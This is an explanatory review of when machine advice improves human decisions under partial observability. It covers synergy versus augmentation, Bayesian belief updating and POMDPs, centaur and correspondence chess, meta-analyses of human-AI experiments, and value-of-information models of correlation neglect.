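# When machine advice improves human decisions under partial observability

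## What counts as an improvement, and what does it mean to see only part of the situation?

Doctors, judges, forecasters and drivers now make many of their decisions with a machine's help. Researchers study when this help leads to better decisions than the person would have made unaided, and when the person and machine together do better than either would alone. Much depends on information, since each has access to only part of the situation, often a different part. The person also has to make good use of the machine's help.

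Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) recounts a case from a Boston hospital that has all of these elements. A patient arrived with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. A language model from OpenAI, using only the written records, pointed to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and this was the correct explanation. Researchers ran the model on the records of past patients, so nobody treated this one on its advice. The doctors had access to images, sounds and the patient's manner, which the text left out.

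The *state* is the set of facts that determine which decision is best, in this case whether the medication had failed or the patient had lupus. An *observation* is what a decision-maker sees of the state, and it is usually incomplete and noisy. The model had only the text of the records, while the doctors could read the records and examine the patient. This is a case of *partial observability* because neither observation revealed the full state. A *belief* is the set of probabilities a decision-maker assigns to the possible states, given what they have observed. A doctor might assign 70% to failed medication and 30% to lupus. *Private information* is relevant information that only one side has, such as the patient's appearance, which only the doctors could see. Both sides had access to the records, but a line deep in a long file that no doctor has time to read is, in practice, private to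 the model.

### Better than what?

Any claim that a machine helped needs a baseline, so we need to measure the performance of the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the machine's help than alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with the machine's help does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) splits synergy into two separate conditions, one of which is augmentation. *Impairment*, the opposite of augmentation, means that the person does worse with help than without it.

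Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experimental design in which people saw an algorithm's answer before giving their own. Two results in the table below come from that design. The last row comes from a trial with 70 clinicians, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues report in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine | Outcome |
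|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation without synergy |
| Classifying bird images (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Diagnosing written medical cases (average score) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% | Augmentation; no synergy found |

With the hotel reviews, the algorithm's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left them 4 points below the algorithm. For every hundred reviews, they changed four more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If their accuracy with help had been 50%, the outcome would have been impairment. The algorithm was equally accurate on reviews and on birds, so no one could have predicted from its accuracy alone which task would produce synergy.

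In the medical row, the difference between the machine alone and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, so the trial leaves open whether the doctors' involvement worsened performance. Augmentation is also measured on average, so advice can improve the overall result while some individual results get worse. Among doctors who consulted the machine after a first attempt, Everett and colleagues found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

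The right baseline depends on which options are available. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right test is augmentation, and the machine's performance alone is irrelevant. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* takes this position for medicine, where its evaluation standard is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, in line with rules that require human oversight. A firm that already runs an automated filter and is considering adding a human reviewer should instead compare the pair with the machine alone. Where the person alone, the machine alone and the pair are all permissible, only synergy justifies the pair on grounds of accuracy, since otherwise one could use the better of the two alone. This standard is hard to meet. The meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found that, on average, assisted people outperform unassisted people but do worse than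 the better of the person or the machine alone.

Synergy is also an incomplete measure of a good arrangement. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a lower error for the pair than for either alone, and point out what this leaves out. A poor doctor and a poor program can achieve synergy by doing slightly better together, even if their joint performance is still poor. The definition ignores the time and effort the gain required, and an overall gain can hide losses for some groups of patients. No one can measure synergy when a decision is made, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

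### Beliefs, and decisions that follow one another

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much a belief should change when a new observation arrives. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A program flags 70% of the patients who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. Of 100,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the program flags 70 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy patients. A flagged patient is therefore one of 1,069 people, 70 of whom are ill, so the belief that this patient has the disease should rise from 0.1% to 70/1,069, or about 6.5%.

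Now suppose that a doctor with the same accuracy examines the patient, without knowing the program's result, and also suspects the disease. The doctor would flag 49 of those 70 ill patients and about 10 of the 999 healthy ones, so the probability of disease rises to 49/59, or roughly 83%. If treatment is worth its risks only above, say, 50%, it would take both flags to justify treating the patient. The *marginal value of advice* is the most that the advice could reduce expected loss given what the person already knows, so the same advice can have a very different value for different people.

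The step to 83% is justified only if the doctor's flags are independent of the program's among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones. If both flags reflect the same laboratory value, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 6.5%. A doctor who moves to 83% anyway is showing *correlation neglect*, treating two judgements as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

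The calculation so far concerns a single decision. The embolism patient needed a series of them, each with consequences for the next, and the standard model for such a series is the partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*. It has these parts:

- States: the conditions the patient might be in, such as a clot that resists the drug or a heart inflamed by lupus.
- Actions: what the decision-maker can do, for instance change the dose, order a test or wait.
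- Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history has no further influence once the present state is fixed.
- Observations: test results, symptoms and other signals, each with a probability that depends on the state and the action.
- Rewards: numbers for how good or bad each state and action is, so that recovery counts in favour and side effects and costs count against.

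The decision-maker in a POMDP never learns the state outright. They start with a belief about it and revise that belief after every action, first allowing for how the action may have changed the patient, then applying Bayes' rule to what they observe next. The resulting belief sums up everything in the history that matters for the next choice, so a plan is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. An action can therefore be valuable for its effect on the patient and for the information it yields. A blood test does nothing for the patient's heart, but it may be worth doing if the result could change the treatment. A drug given as treatment also yields information, since the patient's response is an observation.

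### Different information or different abilities

Pairing a person with a machine can improve decisions only if the two sometimes reach different conclusions. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace these differences to two sources. The first is *information asymmetry*, where the person and the machine have different observations. A program that reads X-rays works from the pixels, while a radiologist can also talk to the patient. The machine can also have information the person lacks, as when a driver-assistance system's laser sensors detect things the driver can't. The second is *capability asymmetry*, where the two process the same observations differently. Software may detect faint variations in an image that a person would miss, and people can often learn a task from a few examples when software needs many.

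The study behind the lupus case mostly concerns capability. In its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians gave second opinions on 79 emergency cases at three moments. At triage, when the least information was available, the model identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By admission to the hospital, the figures had risen to 79.7% for the model and 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians. Bedside examination cannot explain the gap, because the physicians were not treating the patients. The experiment compares the model alone with physicians alone, so it does not show how well a doctor would do with the model's help.

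The two asymmetries are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. If a doctor's judgement improves on a risk score, the doctor may know something the score leaves out, or may make better use of the same data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, separated these explanations by studying 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals use a score with nine inputs. They sorted the patients into 669 groups with identical values on all nine, so no formula using only those inputs could distinguish patients within a group. Yet doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still tended to track which patients later suffered harm, which suggests that the doctors drew on information outside the score. This evidence holds only on average, because most groups contained only a handful of patients. Alur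 and colleagues got firmer statistics by grouping patients with the same total score, and the doctors' decisions were again informative at most score values. But patients with equal totals can differ on the inputs, so the second result might reflect better use of the same data as well as extra information.

Recording more of what the doctor sees could remove an information asymmetry, but a capability asymmetry would persist even if both sides had identical files. The distinction also draws attention to *overlap*, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) treat overlap as something for designers to consider from the start, along with how hard it is for each side to obtain new information. An asymmetry makes a gain possible, but achieving it depends heavily on how the person and machine compare and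 reconcile their differences. Ferrario and colleagues object that Hemmer's scheme locates these differences without explaining that process.

### Advice, delegation and override

Most often, the machine gives *advice* and the person decides, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The person may adopt the machine's answer, keep their own or, where the question allows it, arrive at a third. For example, a valuer who thinks a house is worth 300,000 and sees an estimate of 340,000 can settle on 320,000. A person who simply chooses between the two answers can make two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Someone who made neither error would be correct whenever at least one of the answers was. For the hotel reviews, such a person would have been about 88% accurate if people's mistakes and the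 algorithm's were independent, but the actual accuracy was 69%.

In *delegation*, either the person or the machine decides each case alone. A program might settle the clear cases and pass the rest to a doctor, without the two views on the same patient being combined. Campagner and colleagues distinguish this from integrating two judgements. The difference matters under partial observability because, when one side decides alone, any information available only to the other goes unused.

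In a third arrangement, unlike with advice, the machine's choice takes effect unless the person intervenes. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this as a repeated exchange in which the machine proposes an action and the person either lets it go ahead or *overrides* it with their own. Overriding has a downside, such as the effort of taking the wheel from a self-driving car, so a person may let through an action they consider slightly wrong. Çelikok and colleagues call the pair a *centaur*, a human and a machine that act as one decision-maker.

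Partial observability is a particular problem for centaurs because the human may override a correct action without having seen the evidence for it. Suppose the program in the Boston case could change prescriptions itself, and it correctly proposed treating lupus because of an old entry in the records. A doctor who had not read the entry and believed the clot medication was failing would probably override the program. To prevent this, the program would have to bring the doctor's belief and its own close enough for them to agree on an action, which is called *belief alignment*. That may take an explanation or a further test, and either can use up time the patient needs.

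## How often does a person with machine advice beat both the person and the machine alone?

Chess is the simplest place to look for an answer because both players, and any program that helps them, can see the whole board. A person and a machine therefore differ only in capability, and a person who improves on a program's choice of move has made better use of the same position. Players began teaming up with programs in the 1990s, when the best humans and the best machines were close to equal, and some still do now that the machines are far stronger.

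### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, narrowly lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he tried a format he called *advanced chess*, in which each player consulted a chess program, or *engine*, but chose the moves himself. His six-game match against Veselin Topalov ended 3–3. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the idea was "to create the highest level of chess ever played".

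*Freestyle* chess let a team use any number of people and programs. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large online freestyle event in June 2005, as ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They had American ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players, and ran several engines on three computers. In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who had his own engines and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Two Hydra machines had already been eliminated despite having 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

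The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each of the two then analysed different lines, and when one found a strong continuation, they compared it across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew from long use how each engine tended to evaluate particular types of position. They also tried to compensate for the *horizon effect*, in which an engine that looks a limited number of moves ahead misjudges whatever lies just beyond. In one game of the final, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move best on move 23. The two amateurs moved their queen instead, because this forced Dobrov to misplace his own. Four moves later Fritz 8 still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but he lost the game.

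Part of their advantage came from preparation and knowledge of their opponent rather than from reading the board better. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games, and the pair inferred from Dobrov's slow replies that he had not prepared for it. No engine had that information about Dobrov. It helped the pair choose which positions to aim for, but once a position was on the board, everything that determined the best move was visible.

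In *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov concludes that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. People have repeated this conclusion ever since, but one knockout tournament with a four-game final is thin evidence for it. The next event came out differently. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a team driven by Hydra finished first. Vasik Rajlich, an international master playing with Rybka, an engine he had written, finished second, and Rybka playing unassisted finished third. The organisers expected to return to a slower time limit at the following event so that people could contribute more against the pure engines.

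*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* offers a larger comparison, between 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and nearly the same number by engines playing alone in those years. Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, was used to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but slightly less than half of the top places when performances were ranked by average size of error. Some of the engines had more thinking time than the teams, which may account for part of the difference. Even in the best years for human-computer teams, then, whether they outperformed engines depended on the measure of quality.

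People now do less of the work in human-computer chess teams. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that they mostly decided which engine to trust when two disagreed, rather than adding chess judgement of their own. A program now makes that choice, which has become interesting again because today's engines work on quite different principles. At a freestyle event in 2017, an engine finished first and the best human-computer team came third. Engines are now far stronger than people. The Spectator describes a series of fast games in which an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, 14–2, although it started every game a knight down.

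### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, since they have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If human judgement still added something to a modern engine, some players should add more than others, and those players should win games.

World champions in correspondence chess used to win more games. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner took the fifth title with a score of +12, meaning 12 more wins than losses. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, six wins in 16 games were enough, and in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, the champion had three. Edwards won his own title with a score of +2, and one of his wins came from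 a clerical error.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws in its 136 games. The other ten games were wins only because one player, a former world champion, died during the event. Ten people share the title. A year later, the next report (Tani, 2026) noted that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn. With 15 players, that is about 57 games. Draws also dominate outside the finals, and *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts their share at around 98% in many tournaments. Because the usual tie-breaks no longer work, Nickel has organised a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw.

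Differences in skill between the human players now hardly affect results. In one preliminary group of seven, whose results ICCF lists, six players with ratings from 1938 to 2410 all drew with one another. Under the standard rating formula, the highest-rated of the six should score about 94% of the points against the lowest. But the seventh player, rated 1525, scored nothing.

Edwards also describes what people could add until recently. In one opening, the engines of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead in a dead drawn endgame. He found another move that led to an endgame White could win, but the win was too far ahead for the engines to find. Against the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017, he prepared a move that seemed to lose a piece, both at first glance and in a shallow computer search. Newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, no longer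 have most of these weaknesses. In the world final, he tried to provoke a series of pawn advances from his opponent by shuffling his pieces behind a fixed pawn structure. The first 37 moves of manoeuvring went to plan, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. Edwards thinks such slow manoeuvres may be the main hope left for human players.

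Draws are only weak evidence that the person adds nothing. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw in chess, so a player could improve slightly on an engine and still not win against an opponent whose engine defends well enough. Engines also don't enter these tournaments alone, so there is no direct comparison between an engine and an engine with a person. The results do establish that any remaining human contribution is too small to change the outcome of a game. When neither side has hidden information, a person can contribute only what they do better than the machine, and in chess there is almost nothing left that people do better.

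### A hundred experiments outside chess

Most decisions involve more hidden information than chess and machines that are less dominant than a chess engine. To find out how people and machines perform together in general, Vaccaro and colleagues followed a plan they had registered in advance and searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified if it reported an original experiment, measured the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and gave enough statistics to calculate the size of any difference. Of the 5,126 papers the search returned, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways.

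Requiring all three measurements makes this the best evidence on synergy, but it also excludes any task that a person or a machine cannot do alone. The participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and most of the tasks took place in experiments rather than ordinary work.

Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into an *effect size* called Hedges' *g* so that they could compare measures as different as accuracy on X-rays and errors in house valuations. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and a negative *g* means that the pair did worse than the baseline. Their main results are as follows.

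| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person alone was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the machine alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

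If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pair scored on average 2.3 points below the better of the person and the machine alone, and a *g* of 0.64 means that it scored 6.4 points above the person alone. By the usual conventions, the loss is small and the gain is medium to large. If scores also follow a bell curve, a typical assisted person would score higher than about 74% of unassisted people, and higher than about 41% of the scores achieved by the better of the two alone. Both figures would be 50% if there were no effect.

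So the average experiment found augmentation without synergy, the same pattern as in the hotel reviews. The negative result for synergy is robust, since removing any single effect size, experiment or paper leaves the average between −0.28 and −0.19. The size of the gain over the person alone is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues found that small experiments reported suspiciously large gains, a sign of publication bias, in which disappointing results tend to go unpublished. They did not correct for this, so the true gain is probably below 0.64. They found no such sign for synergy.

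Neither average is a good prediction for a particular system. Only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results comes from testing a limited number of people. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, and many pairs did achieve synergy.

The baseline also relies on knowledge that people may lack in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with whichever side had done better on average, which one can know only after running the experiment. A hospital that has tested neither its doctors nor a new program on its own patients may not know which to prefer. In the hotel review example, choosing between the person and the algorithm by coin toss would give the right answer 64% of the time on average, while the pair was right 69% of the time. Pairing the two can be a sensible hedge for a buyer who does not know which is stronger, even if the pair does worse than the better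 one alone.

### Deciding, creating and who is stronger

About 85% of the effect sizes came from *decision tasks*, where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as diagnoses or image labels. On these tasks, the pair did worse on average than the better of the person and the machine alone. In *creation tasks*, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or a picture, the pair did better on average. But that average comes from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero, so it does not establish synergy in creative work. The difference between the two types of task is still statistically significant.

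Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between person and machine. A person might supply the idea for an image or the special knowledge for a report, and the machine can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each answered the whole question and the person then chose, so some of the work was always redundant. Dividing a decision into parts and giving each to whichever does it better might work better, but only three experiments fixed such a division in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

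The strongest pattern is that the pair usually outperformed both the person and the machine when the person was better alone, but usually did worse than the machine when the machine was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. People classifying birds were more accurate than the algorithm and used it well, while people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance and could not tell the algorithm's good answers from its bad ones.

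This may be right, but the numbers also allow a simpler explanation. The person nearly always made the final decision, so we can think of the pair as starting at the person's level and improving with good advice. Any improvement counts as synergy when the person is better than the machine, but when the machine is better, the improvement must first close the gap between them. Advice raised people's accuracy by 9 points on birds, where they had no gap to close, and by 14 points on hotel reviews, where they started 18 points behind the machine. They gained more on hotel reviews, but not enough for synergy. The averages follow the same pattern. When the machine was better, people improved more over their unaided performance (0.74, compared with 0.46 when they were better) but still fell short of the machine.

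Whatever the explanation, the result means that better machines may not bring synergy. A better machine should improve what people achieve with its help, but it also raises the standard that the pair must beat. Both effects appeared in chess over about twenty years.

Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the machine's answer and showing them its confidence level, made no measurable difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers should pay less attention to both. A later analysis of the same experiments suggests that this conclusion was premature, at least for explanations.

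### What people could have learned

Cramton and Stephen had spent a long time with their engines before they played, and had seen which judgements held up. Participants in a typical experiment had no such opportunity. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to all 74 papers and recorded what each gave people a chance to learn. The usual design was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers given after each case, so participants could not find out how reliable they or the machine were.

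Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this *outcome feedback*, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues used a Bayesian model to compare these with the rest. The average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference was weak, with a *Bayes factor* of only 2.4, which means the data were 2.4 times as probable under a model with the difference as under a model without it. Neither average was clearly different from zero.

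Feedback made a much larger difference in experiments where the machine explained its answers. People who received explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person or the machine alone, with an average of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the average was +0.30, and the Bayes factor of 21 is strong support for a difference. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no apparent difference. Plausibly, people are persuaded by explanations whether or not the answer is right, until they learn from experience which ones to believe. The original analysis averaged over both kinds of experiment, which would hide this pattern.

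These figures cannot show that feedback causes synergy. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to their analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. But the favourable result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. That is too uncertain to predict a particular gain, but it is a good reason to run an experiment that varies feedback between participants.

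If the effect is real, studies may have underestimated it, because most papers report performance averaged over a whole session. This mixes early cases, before people have learned anything, with later ones. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data on individual cases. In these, people moved towards a better-performing machine over time, but only when the task gave them signals that could teach them when to rely on it.

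Partial observability can keep people from learning when to trust the machine. Feedback teaches people most when it is prompt and accurate, and when they can observe something that distinguishes the cases the machine gets right. A person sorting images can get an answer within a second, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened. If the machine's mistakes depend on facts that neither the doctor nor the machine sees, no amount of experience will show the doctor which answers to distrust. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline's argument that some experimenters blame participants for errors that even a perfectly rational person would have made, because the participants had too little information to find the right answer.

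### Stronger machines since 2023

All of these experiments predate July 2023, and the machines have improved a great deal since then. If the pattern in the older data holds, assisted people should now do better than before but fall behind the machine more often. The trial of written medical cases by Everett and colleagues, which measured doctors alone, the language model alone, and doctors with the model, fits that expectation fairly well. With the model's help, doctors closed between 58% and 83% of the gap between their own average score and the model's. In the hotel review experiment, which used a much older algorithm and untrained participants, people closed 78% of the gap.

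Comparisons based on written cases are weak evidence about wards and clinics, where the doctor can examine the patient. In a written case, as in a chess position, the person and the model have the same information. The doctor can add something only by reading the case better, and a model that reads it better than most doctors leaves them little to add. The same applies to the emergency records in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. That study also had no arm with assisted physicians.

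Studies more often fail to test the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues observed that most studies of generative AI, which produces text or images, ask people about their attitudes or experience rather than measuring their performance. Those that do measure performance usually compare people with and without the tool. Such a comparison can establish augmentation but not synergy, however large the improvement, because the tool alone might have done better still.

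Surveys of the literature in 2026 have not changed the overall answer. *AutoAnalysis* agrees with the older meta-analysis, and Turchi and colleagues still say that few studies demonstrate synergy. They attribute this partly to narrow designs, in which people do little more than approve, override or defer to a recommendation. Averaging accuracy scores can also hide a reason for keeping a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point to radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake can have very serious consequences. A person who catches a few of those mistakes may be worth having even if they lower overall accuracy, but only a measure that weighs errors by their consequences would show that benefit.

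## How much can advice add to what a person already knows?

A measure that weighs mistakes by their consequences can also be used to quantify the value of advice. Amin and colleagues use *expected loss*, the average loss from a decision-maker's mistakes. Their framework separates what advice could contribute from what the person actually gains, and explains how informative advice can make decisions worse.

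### The value of a signal

A *signal* is anything a decision-maker observes that bears on the state, such as a doctor's impression or a program's flag. Someone with no signal has only a *prior*, the belief they start with, and can do no better than choose the action with the lowest expected loss under it. The *value* of a signal is the amount by which the best possible use of it lowers that loss. If v(H) is the value of what the person knows, and v(H, A) is the value of that knowledge combined with the machine's advice, the marginal value of the advice is

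v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H).

The earlier example of a rare disease shows how much a signal's value on its own can differ from its marginal value. Suppose that leaving an ill patient untreated and treating a healthy one each count as a loss of 1, so treatment is better only when the probability of disease is above 50%. Of the 100,000 patients, 100 are ill, so treating nobody gives a total loss of 100. One flag, from either the program or the doctor, raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%. That changes no decision, so neither flag has value on its own. Two independent flags raise the probability to 83.1%. Treating only the patients who have both, about 49 ill and 10 healthy, reduces the total loss to about 61. The program's marginal value to the doctor is therefore about 39.

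A program that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be valuable to a novice and nearly worthless to the expert. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value, meaning what it adds to what a person already knows, to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. In one of their constructions, random noise scrambles the machine's signal. Only the person can see the noise and use it to unscramble the signal, so other people learn almost nothing from it.

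### Potential gain and the penalty for misuse

The marginal value assumes that the person uses the advice perfectly. Amin and colleagues therefore split the effect of advice into two parts:

realised gain = marginal value of the advice − penalty for misusing it.

The realised gain is the person's expected loss without the advice minus their expected loss with it. The penalty is the extra loss from using the advice less than ideally. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, the penalty equals the average distance, on the same measure, between the ideal decision and the person's actual one. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the advice impairs the person's decisions.

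Suppose that the two flags in the disease example come from the same laboratory value, so the program's marginal value is zero. A doctor who takes them for independent evidence will believe that every flagged patient has an 83.1% probability of disease and will treat all 1,069. The doctor will then treat 999 healthy patients and miss 30 ill ones, for a total loss of 1,029 instead of 100. The program adds no value to offset this penalty of 929.

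*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much useful information reaches people's decisions, using judgements from 5,524 people about whether videos were deepfakes. A program's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, so they still missed much of what the program could have contributed.

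The formula also assumes that a person deciding alone makes the best possible use of what they know. Real people do not, so advice may also correct mistakes they would have made with information they already had, and the actual gain can then exceed the marginal value.

### Why free advice cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner who receives advice can still choose any plan that was available without it, so their best plan cannot be worse. Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

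*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that a signal cannot lower the average payoff of a person who acts optimally on it. Each action's expected payoff, plotted against the probability of disease, is a straight line. The best action at any probability has the highest line there, so the best available payoff follows a convex curve, one whose slope never decreases. A signal raises the probability in some cases and lowers it in others, but leaves the average unchanged. Because the curve is convex, its average height at the new probabilities is at least its height at the original one. The average payoff rises only if the signal can change which action is best, which a single flag cannot do when the threshold is 50%.

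*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. One is that the person's actions must not change how probable the states are. This can fail in a game against an opponent, where extra information may leave a player worse off. Another is that the person must carry out the plan they made. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are ranges of probability, such as "between 10% and 40%". *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that if such people judge each plan by its worst case, free information cannot hurt them when they may ignore it, but can hurt them when they have to act on it. A hospital that requires doctors to act on every alert removes their option to ignore it, so this guarantee no longer applies.

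Ordinary advice can do harm even when none of these exceptions applies. To make the best use of advice, a person must know how reliable the machine is, how reliable they are, and how the machine's errors relate to their own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies people who lack some of this knowledge. Someone who is wrong about any of these three things may give the advice too much weight, and being free to ignore it does not protect them if they believe it is helping.

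### Shared cues

The marginal value and the penalty both depend on overlap. Amin and colleagues model overlap by treating the evidence about a question as a pool of small pieces, or *cues*. Suppose the state is a number, such as the price a house will sell for. Each cue equals that number plus random noise, which follows a bell curve and is independent of the noise in the other cues. The person and the machine each average the cues they have. The loss is the squared error of the final estimate.

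The *precision* of an average is one divided by the variance of its error, so it is proportional to the number of cues. Let p be the precision of the prior, h the precision of the person's average, and m that of the machine's. The person's expected loss when deciding alone is 1/(p + h), and the machine's is 1/(p + m). The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the number of shared cues divided by the number of cues the machine has. If the machine has three cues and the person knows two of them, λ is 2/3.

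An ideal reasoner would extract the part of the machine's average whose errors are independent of their own. This part has a precision of

(1 − λ)² / (1/m − λ²/h),

which they can add to p + h. If the person and the machine have three cues each, share two of them, and h and m are both 1, the new part has a precision of 0.2. The machine's one unshared cue has a precision of 0.33, but the person sees only the machine's average and cannot fully separate that cue from the other two.

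A person who shows correlation neglect takes the machine's whole average as new evidence. They weight the prior, their own average and the machine's average in proportion to p, h and m. If T stands for p + h + m, they expect a loss of 1/T. But the shared cues push both averages in the same direction, so errors that should partly cancel reinforce one another. The covariance of the two averages is λ/h, and their weights are h/T and m/T, so the extra squared error is 2 × (h/T) × (m/T) × (λ/h). The expected loss is therefore

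1/T + 2λm/T².

This loss is lower than that of the person alone only if m is greater than (2λ − 1)(p + h). When less than half of the machine's information is redundant, this threshold is negative and even a very weak machine helps. When more than half is redundant, a weak machine does harm, because the error from counting the redundant information twice outweighs the benefit of the new information.

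### When advice helps and when it harms

Amin and colleagues illustrate this with p and h both 1 and an overlap of 0.67. The formulas give these expected losses, where lower is better.

| Machine precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Ideal person with advice | Person with correlation neglect and advice | Outcome under neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.511 | Impairment |
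| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 | Synergy |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.415 | 0.456 | Augmentation without synergy |

Under neglect, advice harms the person if the machine's precision is below 0.68. From 0.68 to about 1.10, there is synergy. Above 1.10, the person still does better with advice than without it, but the machine alone does better still. An ideal reasoner would gain from the advice in all three rows and would always do at least as well as the machine.

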